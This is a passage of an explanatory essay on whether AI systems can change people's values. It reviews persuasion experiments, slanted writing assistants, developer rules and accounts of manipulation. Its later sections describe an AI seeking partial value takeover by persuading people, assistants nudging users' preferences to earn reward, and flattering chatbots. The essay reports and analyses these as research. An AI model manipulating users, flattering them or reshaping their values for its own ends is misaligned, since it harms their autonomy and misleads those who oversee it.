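Repeated conversations could change this. Suppose each conversation adds 12.9 points and 40 per cent of the accumulated shift survives from one month to the next. With one conversation a month, the shift would eventually alternate between 8.6 points just before each conversation and 12.9/(1 − 0.4), or 21.5 points, just after it. This generously assumes that every conversation works as well as the first, though someone who has heard the best arguments five times probably has little left to learn from a sixth. But a trusted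 system might become more persuasive with time, and the experiments do not show which effect is larger.

### Experiments on moral judgements

Researchers can use two opposed moral theories to measure something closer to values. Deontology holds that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences, while utilitarianism judges acts by how much they add to overall well-being. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) instructed one version of GPT-4o to argue from deontology and another to argue from utilitarianism. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed all 20 with one of the two versions, chosen at random, and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged them once more without AI.

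Lyu and colleagues scored the answers with a method called process dissociation, which relies on two kinds of dilemma. In one kind, harming someone produces the best overall result, so the two theories disagree. In the other, the harm does more damage than good, so both theories condemn it. Let *p* be the share of dilemmas where the theories disagree in which a person rejects the harm, and *q* the share where they agree. The person's utilitarian and deontological inclinations are then

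*U* = *q* − *p* and *D* = *p* / (1 − *U*).

Someone who rejects the harm in 50 per cent of the dilemmas where the theories disagree, and in 90 per cent of those where they agree, has *U* = 0.4 and *D* ≈ 0.83. A person can therefore score highly on both, which a simple count of verdicts would not show.

Each system strengthened the inclination it argued for and left the other roughly unchanged. Immediately after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73. Because participants were randomly assigned to the groups, neither mood nor practice with the dilemmas can easily explain these differences.

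Lyu and colleagues attribute the persistence to "deep internalization", but the follow-up used the same dilemmas that participants had discussed, so some may simply have remembered their earlier conclusions. In a second experiment, the conversations also affected how people evaluated social and political policies. This is better evidence of a general change in outlook, because participants could not answer the policy questions just by recalling their conclusions about the dilemmas.

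*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim on weaker evidence. The researchers asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate from 1 to 9 how immoral eight acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four rounds, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating without saying so. In the other four, it chatted about neutral subjects, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs. Participants rated each act again right after the conversation, and 47 of them rated the acts again about two weeks later.

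The chatbot argued for leniency if someone's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. This is a problem because ratings would tend to move in those directions anyway, through regression to the mean. People's answers vary from day to day, so an unusually high rating is partly due to chance. The chance part is unlikely to recur, so the next rating will probably be lower. Unusually low ratings tend to rise for the same reason.

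A rough calculation suggests that regression to the mean could explain the whole fall in the ratings that the chatbot tried to lower. If ratings average *m* and the correlation between a person's first and second ratings is *r*, the expected second rating is *m* + *r*(first rating − *m*). Among the 47 people who returned, the ratings that the chatbot tried to lower averaged 7.48 at first, 6.98 just after the chat and 6.81 two weeks later. The other acts averaged 5.58 at first. With *m* = 5.58, a correlation of 0.65 would produce the whole two-week fall without any persuasion, and a correlation that low would not be surprising for ratings of single acts. The rise in low ratings, from 3.19 to 4.67, is harder to explain this way because it would require a correlation of about 0.33, but it comes from only 26 people.

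Teng and colleagues checked for regression to the mean by dividing the acts that participants had not discussed into those with high and low first ratings. During the chat, ratings of these acts stayed the same while ratings of the discussed acts moved, so the immediate effect looks real. Between the end of the chat and the final rating two weeks later, high ratings of undiscussed acts fell, as regression predicts, while those of discussed acts held steady. Teng and colleagues conclude that the persuasion lasted, but the same pattern means that the gap the chatbot had opened between the two sets was closing. They do not report the more useful test, which would compare the total change from first to final rating in the two sets. They also claim that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but regression would make it appear to grow.

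It is also unclear whether participants' values changed. The chatbot was instructed to lower ratings by bringing up the motives of the person being judged, the pressure they were under and whether the harm could be undone. A participant who came to see the manager's decision as less wrong may have thought better of the manager while still valuing fairness as much as before. Participants' views on how severely to punish the acts showed no reliable overall difference after two weeks.

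In a Japanese experiment, *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked 130 people whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five from a runaway trolley, either by pulling a switch or by pushing a man off a footbridge. ChatGPT then argued against each person's answer. About 32 per cent reversed their judgement in the switch case and 37 per cent in the footbridge case. The experiment had no group that answered twice without seeing the arguments, so we can't tell how many would have reversed anyway. People who were less sure of their first answer were more likely to change it, while general trust in AI made no detectable difference. Older people with lower scores on cognitive tests were also more likely to adopt ChatGPT's position in the footbridge case. If this finding holds up, someone controlling a persuasive AI might find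 some groups easier to persuade than the averages suggest.

### Priorities among values

A person's values can stay the same while their relative importance changes. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed a questionnaire to measure this relative importance, in which people read short descriptions of different people and rate how similar each one is to them. It distinguishes personal values, such as achievement and independence, from social ones, such as tradition and concern for others.

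Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, used it to see whether AI systems shift values when nobody asks them to. They gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas. In one, a person had to choose between a better job in another city and a partner who liked the city where they lived. After writing advice on each one, participants answered a third of the questionnaire. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them think without recommending anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

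The conversations shifted people's priorities towards personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's six-point scale (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations), compared with people who only read. Most of the shift came from greater weight on self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power. The difference had vanished by the third dilemma, in the same session of about half an hour. The people who had conversations also spent several minutes longer on the second dilemma, so extra thinking time may have caused some of the shift.

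Rahman and colleagues think the conversation changed which values people were thinking about most, without changing their deeper priorities. The shift faded quickly, which should reassure anyone who fears that casual chatbot use rewrites people's values. But a temporary shift can still affect a decision made while it lasts. A person who takes the job in another city after consulting an AI will live with the result long after her priorities have returned to normal. Systems from three companies moved people in the same direction, although none had been instructed to. If repeated use made such shifts last, they would be an example of value drift without a controller.

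The systems in this experiment were not set up to change people's values, so values might recover more slowly after a deliberate attempt. Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier 30-minute exercise by Arieli, Grant and Sagiv, done without AI, that was designed to make people care more about others. Its effects were still detectable four weeks later.

### Reasons to doubt that people are so easily changed

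The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), partly on evolutionary grounds, that people are much less gullible than is commonly believed. Liars could easily have exploited listeners who believed everything they heard, so natural selection should have favoured people who check claims against what they already know and look for signs of bad faith in the speaker. McKenna's draft paper on persuasive AI, *Sophistry on Steroids?*, draws on Mercier to suggest that there may be a limit to how persuadable people are that no technology will remove. McKenna still worries about persuasive AI, but mainly because a few powerful actors could produce so much of it.

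Research on political advertising gives some support to the view that AI systems would struggle to change people's deepest values. Hackenburg and colleagues cite 59 randomised experiments by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, which found that political ads had small effects regardless of the context, message, sender or audience. If professional campaigners with large budgets struggle to change which candidate someone prefers, a chatbot seems unlikely to easily change that person's deepest values.

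The newer experiments contradict part of the sceptical case. McKenna wrote when the evidence suggested that AI was about as persuasive as people, and doubted that it would ever do much better. AI is now much more persuasive than people in text conversations on policy. But the results still fit Mercier's account quite well, because people responded much more to what looked like evidence than to personal tailoring or appeals to their moral outlook, as they would if they were weighing reasons.

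Their vigilance did not enable them to tell true evidence from false. This may be because people judge a case partly by how many arguments someone can offer for it. That rule would have been sensible when only a well-informed person could produce 37 relevant claims in 15 minutes. The evolutionary argument gives little assurance here because the defences it describes developed against human speakers.

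The comparison with political campaigns is also weaker than it looks, because most campaign messages are brief and one-way. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with an AI was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Campaigns could always have talked to people at length, but they needed a person to hold each conversation.

The size of this bottleneck depends on how often the conversations take place. If a full-time persuader talks for 1,600 hours a year, holding one 14-minute conversation with each of 50 million adults would take about 7,300 persuaders working for a year, which a large organisation could manage. Holding one every week with each adult would take about 380,000. Schools, churches and families have supplied conversation on that scale for centuries, and people usually credit them, and rarely political leaflets, with forming values.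 AI would let a controller supply as much conversation without the staff.

Controlling a persuasive AI would not give people more time or patience to listen to it. Both studies of political persuasion paid their participants, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubted in 2025 that many people would choose to have long, demanding political discussions with an AI. But a controller may not need such discussions, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week for their own reasons. A system that helps with homework, job applications and family quarrels has many chances to favour one value over another.

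### Exposure over years

Barnes worried most about long acquaintance with AI companions and assistants, and none of these experiments comes close to reproducing it. Participants had no history with the persuaders, and the longest programme of moral discussion covered 20 dilemmas in a single stage of a three-week study. People may be more open to a companion they have confided in for years, but they may also learn its habits and discount them.

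The participants were also adults, who already had values of their own. In the previous section's models, the weight people put on their original values limits how far any persuader can change their values. A six-year-old has had less time to form values, so the results for adults may poorly predict how an AI tutor would affect a child.

Evidence about behaviour is also limited, since small donations and policy ratings reveal little about whether someone would look after a parent for ten years. Hackenburg and colleagues note earlier findings that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated, and that conversations packed with information are less effective at getting people to take political action. A persuasive system might therefore change what people say they value without changing how they live.

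Direct evidence on this will be hard to get. Researchers could compare people who use different assistants, but people choose their assistants partly because of the values they already have. A randomised trial would avoid that problem, but few parents would let researchers randomly choose which values an AI tutor teaches their child. Even if some did, researchers would have to wait until the children grew up to find out whether the lessons had lasted.

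## Who decides what a persuasive AI system argues for?

Sooner or later a child will ask an AI tutor whether people have to look after their parents in old age. A developer, a school, a government and the child's family may all have already influenced the answer, although most of them will never have thought about filial duty. Each influences it in a different way. Some of these methods affect far more people than others, and some are much harder for an outsider to notice.

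### Points at which an answer can change

A woman whose father can no longer live alone might ask a chatbot whether moving him into a care home would make her a bad daughter.

The developer acts first, by training a language model to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. The model's starting tendencies therefore reflect what people wrote and what the developer chose to include. A collection heavy in Confucian commentary would presumably lead to a different answer from one heavy in American advice columns. People or other models then compare the model's answers, and the developer uses this feedback to make the preferred kind more likely. If the raters like answers that relieve guilt, the model will tend to reassure her. Some developers also write a document describing how they want a model to behave, and train it to follow that document. The document could require the model to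 lay out several moral views of family duty, or to defend one of them.

A business that builds a product on the model adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation and the user normally does not see. A chain of care homes could instruct its assistant to emphasise the advantages of professional care. The business can also choose which sources the assistant searches. An assistant that searches only the chain's brochures could summarise them accurately and still push the user towards a care home.

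A state can intervene at any of these stages by forbidding some content, requiring other content, or refusing to buy from developers whose models it dislikes.

The user comes last, and can tell the chatbot that she wants advice in a Confucian spirit or let it remember what she has told it before. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes a way that even this kind of control, which looks the most harmless, could go wrong. In the paper's mathematical model, each person has an assistant that keeps a running estimate of her values. At every step, the estimate moves a fraction *k* of the way towards her present values, while her values move a fraction *a* of the way towards the estimate and a fraction *w* of the way towards whatever values would suit her circumstances.

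If those circumstances change by a steady amount *v* per step, her values trail behind them by *v*/*w* without an assistant. Leaving aside random changes and the influence of other people, the equations imply that with an assistant they trail by

(*v*/*w*)(1 + *a*/*k*).

With *a* = 0.1 and *k* = 0.02, she trails six times as far behind. In a sense, the controller is her past self. She may not notice, because in this model people use an assistant more when its estimate is close to their own values, even if both have fallen behind events. The equations are assumptions about how people change, but they suggest that an assistant would hold her back less if it updated its estimate quickly.

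### What developers' rules allow

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. The first version, from 2024, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind", according to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a later version, under which the model should help users make their own decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda.

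The Model Spec also ranks who may direct the model, with OpenAI first, then developers (the businesses that build on its models), then users. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that nobody outside the company can override its hard rules, which mostly concern serious harm and illegality. Objectivity is only a default, which the model should not abandon because of a hint or a change of tone, but a user or developer can override it with an explicit instruction. So the care-home chain could probably give its assistant a point of view.

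OpenAI's rules limit the chain's freedom. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists a rule, ranked above the objectivity default, against helping with the targeted manipulation of political views. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI also commits to not letting anyone use its models for manipulation at scale or for undermining human autonomy. Whether a steady preference for care homes would break either rule depends on what counts as manipulation.

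OpenAI promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. It also says it does not intend to optimise answers for revenue, or for time on the site that doesn't benefit users. These promises are useful because critics can hold the company to them, but outsiders can't easily check whether it keeps them. OpenAI's staff write and approve the rules after taking public feedback, and can change them.

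OpenAI does not want its models to decide which instructions to obey according to the company's own view of what is good for society. It argues that this would put the company "in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The objectivity default does not entirely avoid this. If the chatbot gives equal space to three views of filial duty, the woman may come to think that the duty is optional. Someone who believes that children plainly owe their parents care would not call that answer neutral.

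Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, sets a similar order of authority, with Anthropic first, then the businesses it calls operators, then users. Operators may restrict or adjust what Claude does, but may not turn it against the users it is serving, for instance by having it manipulate them against their interests. Anthropic also asks Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, because a system talking to so many people could affect society far more than one person doing the same. On contested political questions, Claude should by default give balanced information and keep its opinions to itself.

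The two companies differ on how much judgement to give the model. Anthropic wants Claude to have good values of its own and to refuse even Anthropic if the company asks for something clearly unethical. This could protect users if Anthropic's later management wanted to misuse the model, but it also makes Anthropic's original choice of values matter more.

### Owners and governments that intervened

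Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, provides the clearest public examples of someone changing a chatbot's instructions on a contested matter. In February 2025, users discovered that its system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had acted without approval, and the company removed the instruction. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. xAI said that an unauthorised change to the prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and promised to publish Grok's prompts from then on.

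xAI denied having approved either change. If that is true, a single employee could alter what the chatbot told a very large audience, and "the developer" is too broad a term for who controls it. Both changes were crude enough for users to spot. A prompt that made Grok slightly favour one side on many subjects would have been much harder to catch, so the known cases are probably a poor guide to how often this happens.

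The Chinese government uses the law to control what AI systems say. Its interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer such services to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and to keep out content that incites people to overthrow the state. The Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot declined to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 when The Guardian tried it in January 2025. A rule about values can also affect the thousands of ordinary answers in which a chatbot mentions family, work or loyalty, and this is harder to see than a refusal.

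The US government has tried to influence what AI systems say through procurement. In July 2025 President Trump, who had often called AI "woke", issued an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Companies can still sell other models to everyone else, but a developer that wants government contracts may find it easier to adjust a single model for all its customers. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, treat the order as part of a wider political fight over AI, in which Democrats complain about racial and gender bias in the same systems.

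### Slants that users did not ask for

An instruction hidden in a prompt is a means of control only if it affects people who never see it. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested this with a writing assistant. They asked 1,506 Americans to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided, and the rest had an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that offered to continue their text whenever they paused. The researchers inserted a hidden line telling the model to explain why social media is good, or why it is bad. They had also tried retraining the model, which takes more work, but this produced the intended opinion less consistently.

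Participants who used the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue in a given sentence that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a matching effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written unaided. Attitudes shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10 per cent thought the suggestions unbalanced when the assistant agreed with their likely view, compared with 30 per cent when it disagreed.

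Laziness explains part of the effect on the writing, since people who finished quickly followed the assistant more closely. But those who spent four to six minutes writing five sentences still wrote differently from the unaided group. Jakesch and colleagues call the process latent persuasion. The assistant makes some opinions easier to express, and the writer may then come to believe what she has written.

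Several of the same researchers, now led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, ran two more experiments with 2,582 people and published them as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that 1,485 people in the first experiment wrote about standardised tests in schools. An assistant that favoured the tests moved attitudes by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. About 30 per cent of its users accepted none of its suggested words, and their attitudes shifted too. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing and shifted less, so information alone does not seem to explain the effect.

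The second experiment recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Their opinions again moved towards the assistant's position. The death penalty is the closest of these topics to a question of values. Neither experiment followed participants over time, so the shifts may have faded as quickly as others have.

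A chatbot's slant can also influence people who are only looking something up. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a chatbot that, unknown to them, had a liberal slant, a conservative slant or none. They used it to learn about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a kind of marriage that is harder to leave. About 81 per cent began by asking what the subject was, and only about 6 per cent ever asked for the chatbot's opinion. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot nevertheless became more favourable to conservative positions than Democrats who used the neutral one.

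In a second task, the participants played a mayor dividing money among four public services. After talking to the conservative chatbot, Democrats cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Many participants did want advice in this task, and nearly half asked the chatbot for feedback on their budget.

Whoever controls what a search page shows, and where, can also shift people's attitudes. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people imitation search pages about disputed health topics. Summaries that stressed benefits or harms shifted attitudes in the corresponding direction by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Summaries had a larger effect at the top of the page than in the middle, though the difference was clear only for summaries about harms.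 *AI-Supported Information Seeking* describes an experiment on ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates by preference, and reports a strong effect from slanted search results and a smaller one from a flattering tone.

People with firm opinions seem harder to persuade. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), chatbots that appealed to participants' values shifted moderates' views on defence spending, but people at the political extremes tended to resist, and some shifted in the opposite direction. If values are as hard to change as strong opinions, slanted assistants will change them less than they change views on social media or school tests.

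### Do warnings help?

Williams-Ceci and her colleagues warned some participants that the writing assistant was biased and told others afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift in participants' attitudes. "Nothing helped," the senior researcher, Mor Naaman, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

Warnings worked much better in conversations. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026, not yet peer reviewed) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans in which a chatbot tried to change people's minds on political topics. Some participants first read a short notice explaining that people can instruct language models to persuade and that the models may present information selectively. The notice reduced the change in attitudes by about 48 per cent. Also telling participants which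 side the chatbot would argue for made no detectable difference. In a study of 2,144 people by DiGiuseppe and Robison, telling some participants that ChatGPT was biased against their political party reduced its persuasive effect by 28 per cent.

The difference may lie in what people can do with a warning. Someone talking to a chatbot can see that the argument comes from the chatbot and can answer back. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, people who received the strongest warning wrote more and argued more. Someone using autocomplete is writing her own essay and has nobody to argue with. This explanation is only a guess, because the experiments also used different topics, models and wording. If it is right, a controller would persuade a wary audience more effectively with a writing aid than with a chatbot.

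Warning people about a chatbot can also make them less likely to believe it when it is right. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT was instructed to stay truthful and argued for views that most academic economists hold, such as that trade deficits do not shrink a country's wealth. Without a warning, 34 per cent of people gave up their initial misconception, compared with 22 per cent of those who saw the strongest warning. A politician who can't change what a rival's chatbot argues for can still make it less persuasive by calling it biased, whether or not it is.

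### The view that nobody is in control

The researchers chose the slant in all these experiments, so each experiment had a controller. Sceptics can reply that ordinary chatbots get most of their slants from commercial pressure and accidents of training. If they are right, the third premise of the argument is false, and the remaining concern is value drift.

There is good evidence for this view. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) describes research which found that sycophantic chatbots, which tend to flatter and agree, endorse users' opinions almost 50 per cent more than people judging the same situation do. Users trusted these chatbots more and preferred them. A company that trains its chatbot on customers' ratings will therefore tend to make it flattering without anyone deciding to. If the woman hints that she wants permission to choose a care home, the chatbot will probably give it,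 and a neighbour who hints at the opposite will probably hear that family comes first. Both become surer of what they already thought, though nobody decided what the chatbot should argue for in either case.

Models can also develop political slants that nobody planned. In *Large Means Left* (2025), larger language models leaned further left, and the lean varied with the language of the test but did not differ significantly between Chinese and other models. Even Fisher and colleagues' neutral chatbot moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction on topics that liberals usually support. OpenAI acknowledges that training can teach a model behaviour that contradicts the Model Spec, and says it treats this as a serious bug.

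Deliberate attempts to steer a model can also go wrong. In July 2025 Grok published antisemitic posts and praised Hitler, and xAI had to switch it off. The company apologised and partly blamed instructions, apparently meant to make Grok blunter, that had told it not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

The sceptics are probably right about where most of today's slants come from, but a controller can have power over a slant it did not cause. Jakesch's team reversed their assistant's argument by changing one word in a hidden prompt, from "good" to "bad". A developer that knows its model has a slant is also making a decision if it leaves the slant in place.

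This reply works better for politics than for values. Researchers test chatbots for political lean, and politicians complain about it. Far fewer people are likely to check how much a chatbot implies a daughter should give up for her father. Nobody can control a slant without looking for it, so the values in everyday advice may be drifting even at companies that monitor their models' politics closely.

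### How concentrated is control?

The answer depends on whether we count those who can build a persuasive system or those who have an audience for it. Many can build one, because several companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download, retrain and run without the developer's permission. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. A political party, a church or a determined individual could do something similar, and no developer's written rules would prevent it.

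Many people can build a persuasive AI system from an open-weight model, but far fewer have an audience for it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) says that hundreds of millions of people use AI to draft and refine text. A newcomer has to find people willing to talk to its system. There are also fewer developers in control than chatbots on the market, because many products run on the same few models. However, the business behind each product also has some control, because it writes the system prompt.

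Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the possibility that one slanted model could shift a whole population's views if many people used it. In Jakesch's study, an assistant that favoured social media raised the share of people who thought social media good by 10 percentage points. If a tool with that effect reached a tenth of a country's adults, the national share would rise by one point, and if it reached half of them, by five. This assumes that the effect lasts, which nobody has shown for writing assistants.

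Having many companies own AI models does not guarantee that the models will argue for different things. If models from rival companies lean the same way politically, as those tested in *Large Means Left* did, users who switch between them will encounter much the same slant. Whether it would be better for more parties to control persuasive AI is a separate question (*Would it help if many parties held persuasive AI instead of a few?*).

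### The AI system as its own controller

A system might also promote values that no person gave it. In *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, suggests that such a system might do better to start persuading people straight away than to hide its aims until it could seize power, as discussions of AI risk often imagine. Her example is a system whose goal is more red vertical stripes near the letter X. It could design a logo or an emoji with that pattern, give it an appealing meaning and let people spread it. If it already talked to billions of people a day, it could bring up its values directly, hint that the elite share them or take them for granted.

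Grace argues from expected value. Taking over the whole world might give an AI system control of the entire future, but a system with modest abilities has only a slim chance of succeeding. Influence over 1 per cent of the world is much easier to get and might be worth about 1 per cent of the future on average. She doubts that trying to take everything offers an obviously better return on effort. If she is right, people might see strong attempts to change human values well before any system could take over by force. They would also see less of the concealment that AI safety researchers worry about.

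She does not think this would necessarily be bad. People enjoy communicating, and everyone might be better off if AI slowly altered their symbols to satisfy some obscure urge of its own. A commenter on the post replied that stripes are an easy case, but that a system that wanted people to spend all their time making them would be a threat, because its values would leave no room for anyone else's.

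Grace limits her claim to fairly superficial values that change with fashion, such as a liking for opera or for big houses full of relatives. People may have deeper values that stay the same, and she leaves open whether an AI system could change those. Some of the methods she describes are also harder to notice than others. A developer has a reason to retrain a chatbot that argues for stripes, but one that only assumes stripes are good may go unnoticed, as the writing assistants did in the experiments.

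An AI system might change people's values without having unusual values of its own. Tomašev and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that AI agents may acquire a hidden incentive to make people's preferences more predictable. Suppose a developer rewards an assistant whenever users are satisfied. The assistant can earn more reward by serving users' wishes better, or by nudging users towards wishes that are easier to serve. The developer would see satisfied users in its records either way, and might have no reason to intervene.

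## When is changing someone's values persuasion, and when is it manipulation?

A developer that did discover such nudging would still have to decide whether it was wrong. People change one another's values all the time, usually without doing anything objectionable. Philosophers tend to place manipulation between coercion and rational persuasion. Coercion leaves someone no acceptable alternative, as when a robber points a gun at her, while rational persuasion gives her reasons and lets her judge them. Much everyday influence lies between the two, including charm, nagging and flattery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes several competing accounts of which of these influences count as manipulation.

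Three invented cases bring out the differences between these accounts. All of them concern whether grown children owe their parents care.

- An AI tutor teaches a twelve-year-old boy that they do. Its arguments are honest, and the company that runs it believes the conclusion. The tutor never mentions the good arguments on the other side.
- An AI companion has talked to a lonely man every evening for a year. When he says he owes his mother nothing, it is warm and chatty. When he wonders whether he should visit her more, its replies turn short and cool.
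- An AI assistant answers a woman's questions about looking after her father at home. Everything it tells her is true, but it picks facts about exhausted carers and lost earnings, and leaves out the many people who were glad they did it.

### Four accounts of manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. An influence is covert if she is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. For example, Uber has told drivers who tried to log off that they were a few dollars short of an arbitrary total. People dislike stopping just before a goal, and a driver who stays on the road may never realise that the message exploits this.

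The main objection to defining manipulation as hidden influence is that some manipulation is open. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father considers dangerous. He keeps telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels, even though she can see exactly what he is doing. Klenk grants that requiring secrecy would have helped distinguish manipulation from both acceptable influence and coercion. If someone understands an influence and goes along willingly, it is hard to say what is wrong with it, and if she goes along unwillingly, it looks like coercion. An account that allows open manipulation has to draw these distinctions another way.

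A second account says that manipulation bypasses reason. It best fits subliminal advertising as people popularly imagine it, in which a hidden message makes viewers want a drink without thinking about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that hardly anything bypasses reason so completely. Janice, for example, thought about her trip. But if the account covers every influence that is not strictly rational, far too much counts as manipulation. Much ordinary moral persuasion appeals to feelings, as when someone asks a daughter to imagine being old and alone.

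Massimo Renzo has proposed a version that avoids both problems. In his view, a manipulator relies on the other person's ability to reason, but arranges things so that it leads her to do something she has no good reason to do, or to do the right thing for the wrong reason. This describes many real cases well, but it requires a view about which reasons are good.

Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers Robert Noggle's account the most significant of the recent efforts to define manipulation. In Noggle's original version, from 1996, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters less to the choice. Shakespeare's Iago does all of this to Othello, giving him a false belief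 about his wife, unwarranted jealousy and an obsession with a handkerchief.

Nagging is a problem for Noggle's account, because parents who finally buy their teenager a phone to get some peace may not have acquired any faulty belief or emotion. He replied in 2025 that they make a different sort of mistake, which is acting against their own better judgement. Philosophers also disagree about whose ideals determine what counts as faulty. Noggle's original version used the influencer's ideals, which implies that a sincere fanatic never manipulates anyone, however mistaken he is. Using objective ideals instead would require someone to specify what they are.

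On Klenk's own account, a manipulator chooses whatever method works, without caring whether it shows the other person reasons to do, think or feel what the manipulator wants. Klenk originally called this carelessness. He explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that he dropped the word because it suggested laziness, whereas a manipulator may plan with great care.

This account suits software well. One of the systems that Hackenburg and colleagues tested sent the draft reply predicted to affect the listener most, whether or not its argument was sound. Klenk can call this manipulation without deciding whether a machine has intentions, a decision that most other accounts seem to require.

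Someone who dresses smartly for a job interview is a difficult case for Klenk's account. She picks the suit for its effect, and it reveals very little about how she will work, yet few people would call her a manipulator. Janice's father may also be a difficult case. In Barnhill's version, he thinks Janice ought to feel guilty for worrying her parents so much, so he may be trying to show her what he takes to be a good reason. If so, Klenk's account may not count him as a manipulator, although Klenk used the case to refute the idea that manipulation must be hidden.

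### What the accounts say about the three cases

| Account | Tutor | Companion | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Manipulates if the boy could not easily learn that there is another side | Manipulates until the man notices the pattern | Manipulates if the woman could not easily discover the selection |
| Bypassing reason | Does not manipulate | Manipulates if its warmth works on him like conditioning | Manipulates only in Renzo's version |
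| Faulty attitudes | Manipulates if the boy becomes surer than the full range of arguments warrants | Manipulates if he takes its approval as a sign that he is right | Manipulates by drawing her attention away from facts that matter as much |
| Indifference | Depends on why the company left out the other side | Manipulates | Depends on how the assistant picks the facts |

The companion fares worst under the four accounts, but none of them quite captures what is wrong with it. Some philosophers count pressure short of coercion as manipulation. In an example by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a patient who is not convinced he needs a drug takes it because his doctor would be upset if he refused. The companion puts much the same pressure on the man. However, pressure explains compliance better than it explains a change in values. The man might stop mentioning his mother but still feel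 that he owes her something. The companion changes his values only if he comes to believe what he first said to please it.

No answer can include every fact, and any choice will favour something, but the assistant can still be at fault if it selects facts to move the woman when it could have selected them to help her decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point with the example of a crowded train. Passengers can't help bumping into each other, but this doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes.

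Facts can also mislead even when the reasoning is sound. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who is persuaded to feed a child a nutritious meal and cannot know that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. The paper counts giving relevant facts and sound reasons as rational persuasion, and accepts that this can do harm when the listener knows too little. The woman's position is worse, because the assistant knows which facts she lacks.

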